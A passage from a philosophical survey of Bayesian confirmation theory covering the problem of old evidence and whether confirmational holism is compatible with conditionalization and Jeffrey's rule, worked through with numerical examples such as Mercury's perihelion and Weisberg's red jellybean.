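The person did actually hold their *past* credences, but these often do not include the one we need. Confidence in an observation may grow gradually, so there is no last moment before the person learned it. Nobody in 1860 had any credence in general relativity, because nobody had thought of it.

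### Learning what the theory entails

Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, separates two questions: how the advance of Mercury's perihelion could have raised Einstein's confidence in 1915, and why we still call it evidence for relativity when it no longer changes anyone's mind. He answers the first by saying that Einstein learned something new, namely that his theory entails the advance. He leaves the second to some version of Howson's approach.

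Standard Bayesianism doesn't allow a person to be unsure whether H entails E, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1 from the start. Garber finds that absurd. He writes that not knowing the smallest prime number above a million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress has. He therefore treats "H entails E" as a separate claim that a person can be unsure of. He requires only that the person's credences respect the fact that if H is true and entails E, then E is true.

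In one of his examples, E is already certain and the credences are as follows.

| | H entails E | H does not entail E |
|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| H is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The probability of H is 0.4 at first. When the person learns that H entails E, it rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75.

Garber proves that credences like these are always possible, but not that anyone ought to have them. If the top row were 0.1 and 0.3 and the bottom row 0.3 and 0.3, the same discovery would lower the probability of H from 0.4 to 0.25. Richard Jeffrey tried to fill this gap by assuming that a theory becomes no less probable when we learn that it settles whether E is true. Sprenger objects that this confuses being worth investigating with being probable. A theory that makes precise predictions about the tides is more worth investigating than one that makes none, but it also runs a greater risk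 of being false.

John Earman pointed out that Jeffrey's assumption also has an odd mathematical consequence. Suppose we think H is as likely to entail E as to entail not-E. Since we know E is true, H must be false if it entails not-E. For Jeffrey's assumption to hold, learning that H entails E must then at least double H's probability, which is impossible for any theory whose probability starts above 1/2.

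Earman's more basic complaint was that Garber had answered a different question. People say that Mercury's advance supported relativity, not that a fact about logic did. Garber's proposal still works as an account of Einstein's own confidence, since Einstein did have to work out what his theory implied, and his published paper on Mercury still lacked a proof that his solution was the only one. But Earman is right if we want to know what the advance is evidence for. Once Einstein had learned the entailment, it too became old evidence, and on his new credences it supported nothing. The woman in Huber's example had no entailment to discover, since she knew from the start what "all Scots wear kilts" implied about Stephen.

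Glymour accepted that discovering a connection between theory and evidence is what matters. He concluded that philosophers should study the connection itself, as he did with bootstrapping, and that degrees of belief are at best a by-product.

### Two later models

Sprenger combines Howson's approach with Garber's. He imagines a scientist who understands the theories and how they bear on observations, but who reasons imperfectly and does not know the full record of what astronomers have seen. He then proves that learning "H entails E" raises this scientist's credence in H, given E, under three conditions:

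- If H is true and entails E, then E is certain.
- If H is false, learning that it entails E makes no difference to the probability of E, which is above zero. Suppose we know that Steven has cancelled a ski trip. If he tells us that he would have bought a jacket for it, we have no more reason than before to expect him to buy one.
- E is not too probable if H is true but does not entail it.

To add this to the invented numbers, suppose the scientist starts with a credence of 0.2 in relativity and thinks there is a 10% chance that it entails the advance, whether or not it is true. The advance has a probability of 0.05 unless relativity is true and entails it. Learning of the advance then raises the theory's probability from 0.2 to 0.42, and learning of the entailment raises it to 0.83. On this model, the observation and the logical discovery both contribute.

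In *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, Eva and Hartmann (2019) doubt that Sprenger's description picks out one set of credences. For instance, equally competent cosmologists disagree about how far their data support the existence of dark matter. Eva and Hartmann also reject the third condition, because a person can be nearly certain of E for reasons unconnected with H. Someone sitting at a desk may be almost sure that it is sunny outside, though the two facts are unrelated. This second objection is weaker, because if H is just as likely to entail E when H is false as when H is true, Sprenger's condition requires only that E be less than certain. The condition is more demanding when entailing E would itself make H less probable, and in such cases we should not expect discovering the entailment always to help H.

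Eva and Hartmann propose that old evidence supports a theory when we become more confident that the theory is the only available one that explains it. Urbain Le Verrier had tried to explain Mercury's orbit with an unseen planet, Vulcan, and Hugo von Seeliger with a ring of matter around the Sun, but by 1915 neither explanation was a serious competitor to relativity. Suppose relativity has a probability of 0.8 if it is the only available explanation and 0.1 if it is not. If our confidence that it is the only one rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the theory's probability rises from 0.24 to 0.73.

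This fits the Mercury case well, and it explains why a theory gains little from explaining something that all its rivals also explain. But a theory can gain support without being the only explanation, as the theory with classical fields did in the earlier example, although a rival gained just as much. Earman's complaint also applies to Eva and Hartmann's model, since it describes a change in someone's confidence about the theories.

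### Ur-priors

Meacham discusses a way to keep the principle of total evidence without using current credences to measure support. Each person has an *ur-prior*, a probability function U that encodes how to respond to any body of evidence. Their credence in H at any time should be U(H | everything they know at that time). We can then say that E supports H relative to K when U(H | E & K) is greater than U(H | K), even for someone who already knows E. In the invented example, the probability of relativity under U is 0.2 without the advance and 0.83 with it, and neither number changes after 1915.

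Ur-priors also help with forgetting. Suppose you see a fair coin land heads and later forget the result. Under conditionalization, your credence in heads must stay at 1, because no later evidence can reduce it. With an ur-prior, it can return to 1/2, because you no longer have the evidence.

Philosophers disagree about what U represents. It could be a person's first credences, but few, if any, infants have opinions about gravity. It could be the person's standards for judging evidence. Those standards can change, though, as when a physicist comes to care more about simplicity and less about unifying different phenomena. Mercury's advance could then support a different theory for that physicist, or support the same theory more or less strongly, without any new observation. Or U could be the credences that someone *should* have with no evidence, which may be the same for everyone.

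Hawthorne and Climenhaga, who distinguish degrees of support from degrees of belief, can say that a hypothesis gives E a certain likelihood whether or not anyone has observed E. Howson also gave up his counterfactual approach. In *Putting on the Garber Style? Better Not* (2017), he argued that there is a straightforward Bayesian solution, which Eva and Hartmann describe as objective. Jefferys goes further in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data* and says that Glymour's argument contains an elementary error. Huber, who worries about first credences, agrees that only an objective starting point would help.

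| What we use to measure support | What support is then relative to | Does it need a universal function? |
|---|---|---|
| Current credences | Everything the person knows, so old evidence supports nothing | No |
| Past credences | The person's opinions before they learned E | No |
| Counterfactual credences | The person's imagined opinions without E | No |
| Changes in confidence that H entails E, or is the only explanation of it | The person's opinions just before the change | No |
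| An imagined scientist's credences | Opinions that competent scientists would share | No, but it needs wide agreement |
| Ur-priors as personal standards | The person's way of judging evidence | No |
| Objective degrees of support | Only the background K | Yes, at least for the likelihoods |

Huber's conclusion is too strong when applied to the *direction* of support in the Mercury case. If general relativity and K together entail the advance, the advance supports the theory on every probability function that leaves both open given K, as the earlier test showed. People with different ur-priors will therefore agree that the advance supports relativity, though not always on how much. A universal function matters more when H does not entail E, as with the stranger's report, which Ruth and Sam judged in opposite ways.

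A universal function would still not tell us what to put in K. If K includes the observatory records that establish the advance, then the advance adds nothing, whatever the function. If K is empty, relativity makes no prediction about Mercury, because the calculation needs facts about the Sun and the planet's orbit. If K may include any assumption we like, almost anything can gain support. For example, given the assumption "if astrology is true, Mercury's perihelion advances", the advance supports astrology. Bayesians usually reply that such an assumption is too improbable to take for granted. Einstein was careful to say that he had derived the advance without any special hypotheses. When physicists say that the advance supports relativity, they seem to mean that it does so relative to what they know about the solar system apart from the advance and the observations that revealed it.

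## Whether any evidence is immune to changes of background belief

So far, we have assumed that a person already has the evidence E, such as a test result or the advance of Mercury's perihelion, and asked what it supports. But people get their evidence from experience, and their background beliefs can also affect what an experience gives them reason to believe. If no change in our other beliefs could make us lose some piece of evidence, then at least our having that evidence would not depend on background beliefs.

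### Confirmational holism

Suppose Ruth glances at a jellybean and becomes confident that it is red. She then learns that the lamp in the room makes everything look red. This removes her reason for thinking that the bean is red, though it doesn't show that the bean is some other colour. The news about the lamp is a *defeater*, a proposition that weakens or removes the support for a belief when someone accepts it.

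*Confirmational holism* is the view that what an experience supports always depends on background beliefs. In the strong form that Jonathan Weisberg discussed in 2009, for any experience and any proposition there is a possible defeater, and how far the experience should make us believe the proposition depends on how far we believe the defeater. Confirmational holism is about observation itself, whereas the holism of Duhem and Quine was about which assumption to blame for a failed prediction.

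Holism is compatible with the earlier finding that "this card is the ace of spades" can never count against "this card is a spade". We still have to see the card before we can use the first claim as evidence, and we may later learn that the light was too poor to tell a spade from a club.

*Foundationalists* hold that some beliefs need no support from other beliefs, and that all our other justified beliefs rest on these. In *Cognitive Mobile Homes*, Greco describes a traditional version in which the foundations are beliefs about our own minds. On this view, we can be wrong about whether there is a red apple in front of us, but if we are paying attention, we can't be wrong about whether we seem to see one. This fits well with conditionalization, because we can conditionalize on how things seem and work out from there how they probably are.

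Many contemporary foundationalists make a weaker claim than immunity. Some hold that seeing a red hat justifies us in believing that the hat is red, even if we have no prior reason to think that the light is normal. They can still accept that we would lose this justification if we learned that the lamp was tinted. So evidence might support a belief without any background assumptions and still be defeated by a change in background belief. Only evidence that nothing could defeat would be a counterexample to strong holism.

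### Jeffrey's rule

Ordinary conditionalization does not allow such defeat, because once Ruth has conditionalized on "the bean is red", her credence in it stays at 1. Richard Jeffrey's more general rule looks more promising, because it does not require certainty.

*Jeffrey conditionalization* starts from a *partition*, which is a list of propositions exactly one of which is true. The experience gives each of them a new probability. The new credence in any other proposition A is then an average of the old conditional credences, weighted by these new probabilities. With the partition "red" and "not red", the formula is

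new P(A) = P(A | red) × new P(red) + P(A | not red) × new P(not red).

Suppose Ruth starts with a credence of 0.1 that a bean is red, and a glance raises this to 0.75. She also believes that 80% of red beans and 10% of other beans taste of cherry. By Jeffrey's rule, her credence that the bean tastes of cherry then rises from 0.17 to 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.625. If the glance had made her certain that the bean was red, the rule would have given the same result as ordinary conditionalization.

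The rule assumes that the experience does not change any credence conditional on a member of the partition, a condition philosophers call *rigidity*. This is reasonable for the flavour, since Ruth learns about it from the glance only by learning about the colour, and she still thinks that 80% of red beans taste of cherry. When rigidity holds, there is a sure-loss argument for Jeffrey's rule, like the one for the probability axioms. Trpin (2019), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, warns that even then some sequences of uncertain but accurate observations can foreseeably mislead someone who follows the rule.

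### The red jellybean

In Weisberg's main example, Ruth sees a jellybean in a room with red-tinted light. Before she looks, she should regard the bean's colour and the light's tint as independent, as they would be if someone had picked the bean from a jar and chosen the lamp by rolling dice. Suppose she gives the tinted light a probability of 0.01, whatever the bean's colour.

The glance raises her credence in "red" from 0.1 to 0.75. If she updates by Jeffrey's rule on "red" and "not red", rigidity keeps the probability of tinted light at 0.01 given either colour, so it is still 0.01 overall. When she then learns that the light is tinted, Bayes' theorem gives

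P(red | tinted) = P(tinted | red) × P(red) / P(tinted) = 0.01 × 0.75 / 0.01 = 0.75.

Her credence that the bean is red stays at 0.75, but it should fall back to 0.1, because in this light the bean would have looked red whatever its colour.

The same thing happens with any numbers. If a defeater is independent of every member of the partition before the experience, it is still independent of them afterwards, so learning it can't change their probabilities. Yet defeaters for perception are usually independent of what we perceive until we perceive it. For example, before Ruth sees a bean, whether she is hallucinating is independent of the bean's colour.

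### Holism and the order of experiences

Updating should also be *commutative*, meaning that the same experiences in a different order should lead to the same credences. Ordinary conditionalization is commutative, since learning E and then F rules out the same possibilities as learning F and then E. Jeffrey's rule seems not to be. If one glance sets Ruth's credence in "red" to 0.75 and another sets it to 0.6, she ends up with whichever number came second.

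Marc Lange replied in 2000 that reversing the order of the probabilities does not reverse the order of the experiences. A glance that lowers Ruth's probability that the bean is red from 0.75 to 0.6 halves her odds. One that raises it from 0.1 to 0.6 multiplies her odds by 13.5, so it must have been a very different experience. Lisa Cassell objects that this does not rescue Jeffrey's rule. She argues that if the rule's inputs depend so much on what came before, they are the wrong kind of input.

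Hartry Field suggested in 1978 that the input should measure what the experience contributes, apart from the person's earlier credences. We can do this with Bayes factors. The first glance multiplies the odds by 27, from 1/9 to 3, and the second halves them. Ruth ends up with odds of 1.5, a credence of 0.6, whichever glance comes first.

But suppose Ruth learns about the tinted light *before* she looks at the bean. If the glance still has a factor of 27, it raises her credence in "red" from 0.1 to 0.75, even though she knows that everything looks red in this light. A holist will say that the factor should be 1 for her. But if the factor depends on what she already believes, the order matters again. She ends up at 0.1 if she learns about the light first, and at 0.75 if she looks first.

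Weisberg concluded that neither form of conditionalization can satisfy both holism and commutativity. He blamed this on conditionalization itself, which he called "inherently anti-holistic". In *Confirmational Holism and Bayesian Epistemology* (1992), David Christensen had already questioned whether Jeffrey's rule could combine holism with degrees of belief.

### Updating on how the bean looks

Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applied the rule to a partition on which rigidity clearly fails, and that the right partition allows for later defeat. Ruth's glance changes her opinion about the bean's colour. It also changes what she should think about the light if the bean turns out not to be red, because she would then need to explain why it looked red.

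Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, considers someone whose experience affects only their credences in "red" and "not red". Such a person would not believe they had just seen the bean. For all they could tell, someone had told them its colour, or a lapse of rationality had made them more confident. News about the light would therefore give them no reason to change their mind. This is persuasive, since our only reason to expect Ruth's credence to fall is that she knows she formed her opinion by looking.

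We can add this knowledge by having Ruth conditionalize on "the bean looks red". Suppose the bean has a 90% chance of looking red if it is red or the light is tinted, and a 2.5% chance otherwise.

| | Before the glance | Probability of looking red | After the glance | After learning that the light is tinted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bean, tinted light | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.007 | 0.1 |
| Red bean, normal light | 0.099 | 0.9 | 0.740 | 0 |
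| Other bean, tinted light | 0.009 | 0.9 | 0.067 | 0.9 |
| Other bean, normal light | 0.891 | 0.025 | 0.185 | 0 |

After the glance, the probability that the bean is red is about 0.75, as before. But once Ruth learns about the light, it falls to 0.1, as it should.

The table also shows where rigidity failed. Given that the bean is not red, the probability that the light is tinted rises from 1% to about 27%, because tinted light would explain why the bean looked red. The two propositions were independent before the glance and are dependent after it. The glance also raises the overall probability of tinted light from 1% to about 7.5%.

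The conflict with commutativity disappears too. Before Ruth knows anything about the light, "the bean looks red" has a Bayes factor of about 27 for "the bean is red". If she already knows that the light is tinted, the factor is 1. Her credence that the bean is red ends up at 0.1 whichever she learns first, and her credences determine the factor, so we don't have to adjust it by hand.

More recent defences of Jeffrey's rule also depend on the choice of partition. Lange (2024), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization Permits Undermining*, argues that the objection fails if the partition captures the direct impact of the evidence. McGrew (2014), in *Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean*, recommends using the rule only for particular propositions, instead of updating everything we believe on the most obvious partition. Ruth could then use "red" and "not red" to update her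 beliefs about the flavour but not about the light. McGrew accepts that this does not solve the problems of commutativity and of choosing the inputs, and that they become more pressing once we recognise how much depends on background information.

### Whether "it looks red" can be defeated

Once Ruth has conditionalized on "the bean looks red", her credence in that is 1 and can't fall. So this solution works only if nothing could give her reason to doubt how the bean looks. In *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, Gallow thinks a holist will say that something could. Suppose she learns that a neuroscientist has given her a drug that makes people bad judges of how colours appear to them. Before she glanced at the bean, whether she had taken the drug was independent of how the bean would look. If she conditionalizes on "the bean looks red", it remains independent,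 and the original problem recurs for her belief about how the bean looks.

She could retreat to "the bean *appears* to look red", but the holist will find a defeater for that as well. Gallow compares this to moving a bump in a carpet.

Philosophers disagree about whether we can be wrong about appearances. Eric Schwitzgebel argues that we are poor judges of our own experience, while Declan Smithies defends the traditional view. In an eye test, it can be hard to say which of two lenses makes the letters look sharper. It is much harder to imagine being wrong about whether a bright red bean looks red. But strong holism requires only a *possible* defeater, and the drug seems to be one even in the case of the bean.

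A foundationalist could reply that the drug affects Ruth's judgement about how the bean looks but doesn't change the look itself. If her evidence is the look itself, she still has it when she doubts her judgement. Her evidence is then immune to defeat, but she can't always tell what it is, and so what to conditionalize on. Williamson accepts a similar consequence of his view that evidence is knowledge. But a foundationalist who wanted a domain where careful reflection always leads to the truth would lose most of what made the view attractive.

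### Evidence with conditions attached

Gallow proposes a new rule that does not need an immune proposition. It works even if every belief we get from experience is open to defeat, though Gallow does not argue that holism is true.

In Gallow's example, Sabeen sees a cube that looks red. She had thought it equally likely to be red or green, and she gives a probability of 0.1 that the light is a trick light, which can make a cube of either colour look red or green. If the light is normal, her evidence is that the cube is red. If it is a trick light, she has no evidence about the cube's colour. So the evidence she gets from the experience depends on a background theory.

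This is not the same as learning "if the light is normal, the cube is red". Conditionalizing on that would rule out a green cube in normal light and raise the probability of a trick light from 10% to 18%. The same method would also have raised it to 18% if the cube had looked green, so Sabeen would know beforehand that she would become more suspicious of the light whatever she saw. A bookmaker could exploit this. Before she looked, he could charge her $99, which she would consider fair, for a bet that pays $110 if the light is normal. Afterwards he could buy it back for $90.

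On Gallow's rule, Sabeen works out what to believe under each theory, using the evidence she has if that theory is true. She then averages the results, weighted by how probable she thought each theory was:

new P(A) = sum of P(A | theory and its evidence) × P(theory).

The cube is certainly red if the light is normal, and has a 50% chance of being red if it is not. So her credence in "red" rises from 0.5 to 1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. If she then learns that the light is a trick, her credence returns to 0.5. To allow for the neuroscientist's drug, we add the theory that she has taken it and has no evidence even about how the cube looks.

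The rule as it stands never changes the probabilities of the background theories. That is wrong if, for example, the trick light makes cubes look red twice as often as green, since a red appearance should then slightly raise the probability of a trick light. Gallow's extended rule compares how well the theories predicted what she has learned according to all of them. According to both theories about the light, she has learned that the cube looks red, so the probability of a trick light rises from 10% to about 13%.

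Applying the rule to one experience at a time can also give results that depend on the order of the experiences. Gallow avoids this by having Sabeen keep her initial credences and apply the rule to all her evidence at once. Her initial credences then work much like the ur-priors discussed earlier, and the order of her experiences makes no difference.

### Miller's defence of Jeffrey's rule

Miller (2019), in *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning*, shows that Gallow's rule is a special case of Jeffrey's. Each cell of the partition combines a background theory with its evidence, and the cell's weight is the theory's probability. Gallow's rule is therefore rigid too.

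Jeffrey had suggested using combinations for a different reason. A hat that looks red and dirty may be both, so "red" and "dirty" do not form a partition, but the four combinations of red or not and dirty or not do. Miller applies the same idea to defeaters. For the jellybean, the partition is the four rows of the table above, and the experience gives each row its new weight. Rigidity still holds for each row, but it no longer stops "red" and "tinted" from becoming dependent.

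This solution has a drawback, which Miller acknowledges. The new weights already reflect the fact that tinted light is a defeater, so Jeffrey's rule does not explain why it is one. Greco quotes Weisberg's complaint that in solutions like this "our input rule is doing all the work". The partition also has to include every defeater that might come up later. Twenty possible defeaters give over a million combinations, and the partition would still omit any defeater that nobody has thought of.

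Gallow's rule explains a little more, because it works out the weights from the person's earlier credences, but Miller argues that these weights are often wrong. On Gallow's rule, the only reason to doubt the evidence is doubt about the background theories. But someone looking at a cloth by candlelight may be certain that their eyes and the light are working as usual, and still be unsure whether the cloth is green or blue, because the experience itself is unclear. The jellybean example has the same problem. If Ruth's evidence in normal light is that the bean is red, Gallow's first rule raises her credence to 0.99 and the extended rule to about 0.93, not to 0.75. Neither rule allows for the chance that she misjudges a bean's colour in normal light.

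Another of Miller's objections is less convincing. Suppose I think the light is equally likely to be normal or red, and I give a probability of 0.2 to a certain hat being red. I then look at the hat, and it appears red. Some philosophers, following G. E. Moore, hold that an experience like this can make me 90% confident that the hat is red, even if I had no prior confidence that the light was normal. Gallow's extended rule does not allow this. A hat is more likely to look red in red light, so the probability of normal light can't rise above 0.5, and my credence that the hat is red can't rise above 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. That limit seems right, because 90% is too confident when there is an even chance that the light would make any hat look red.

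Jeffrey's rule allows 0.9 here because it barely restricts the weights, so it would also allow 0.2 or 0.99. Miller's defence therefore shows that Jeffrey's rule is consistent with holism, but does not determine what to believe after a particular experience. Weisberg seems to want a theory that does. According to a note in Miller's earlier *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning* (2015), Weisberg takes the puzzle as a reason to replace subjective Bayesianism with an objective version, in which people update directly on their perceptual states.

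### Greco's contextualism

Greco keeps ordinary conditionalization and rejects the assumption that there must be one answer to what a person's evidence is. On Greco's view, in every conversation or inquiry some propositions count as certain evidence, but no proposition does so in all of them. This is a form of foundationalism in which the foundations change with the context.

Suppose we read in a newspaper that most voters in Salem intend to vote for a ballot measure, and we conclude that it will pass. Ordinarily we can take the voters' intentions as our evidence. If we then read that opponents are about to launch a very persuasive advertising campaign, this defeats the support that the intentions gave our conclusion, because the intentions and the campaign together are not good evidence that the measure will pass.

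Now suppose we read instead that the poll behind the story had a flawed method. If our evidence is that most voters intend to vote for the measure, this should not matter, since the measure will probably pass if they do, however bad the poll was. Greco answers that once we take the possibility of a bad poll seriously, we no longer count the voters' intentions as evidence, only the fact that a poll reported them. If the newspaper later admits that it misreported the poll, our evidence becomes only that the newspaper reported this result.

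| What we treat as certain | What can defeat the support | What would make us retreat |
|---|---|---|
| Most voters intend to vote for the measure | The advertising campaign | Doubts about the poll |
| A poll reported that they do | The campaign or a flaw in the poll | Doubts about the newspaper's account of the poll |
| The newspaper reported such a poll | The campaign, a flaw in the poll or a correction | Doubts about what we read |

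In each row, defeat comes from adding to our evidence, never from removing any of it, so conditionalization can handle each case. Greco thinks there is no principled point at which we must stop retreating, though in practice we rarely go far. We also don't have to retreat whenever someone raises a doubt, since we can refuse to take it seriously.

The view also explains why no belief *seems* immune to defeat. To ask whether a belief could be wrong, we have to consider how it might be, and this usually moves us into a context where we no longer treat it as certain.

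This preserves weaker versions of both holism and conditionalization. Each context still contains evidence that nothing can defeat, so strong holism is false within it, but every proposition is open to defeat in some other context. When we stop treating the voters' intentions as evidence and rely on the poll, our credence in those intentions drops below 1, and conditionalizing can't lower a credence of 1. Greco can instead say that in any context, our credences should be our initial ones conditional on whatever counts as our evidence there. That preserves conditionalization as a rule about total evidence, but not as a rule for getting from yesterday's credences to today's.

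Greco acknowledges that this requires an unusually deep form of contextualism. Many contextualists think only words like "knows" or "justified" depend on context. On a simple view of this kind, a belief counts as justified if it is probable enough, and context affects how probable it must be but not how probable it is. David Lewis's contextualism also has a fixed part, because he held that our evidence is always the content of our experience and memory. On Greco's view, both the evidence and the probabilities vary with context.

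Suppose the measure has a 90% chance of passing if most voters intend to vote for it, and a 30% chance otherwise. While we take it as given that most voters intend to vote for it, we are 90% confident that it will pass. Then someone asks whether the poll can be trusted. Suppose that, given the poll's report, there is an 80% chance that most voters do intend to vote for the measure. The probability that it will pass is now 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, although we have learned nothing new about the poll or the voters. If we have to bet on the result, we need to know which number to use. Greco suggests that an ordinary proposition stops counting as evidence when the possibility of error becomes salient. That describes how people tend to behave, but it doesn't settle whether they were right to raise the doubt or ignore it.

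The view also has an uncomfortable consequence. If everyone in a group takes a newspaper's reports for granted, those reports may count as certain evidence in the group's conversations. Outsiders can still deny, in their own conversations, that the reports are evidence. But on the standard form of contextualism, outsiders may have to accept that the group's members speak truly when they call the reports evidence.
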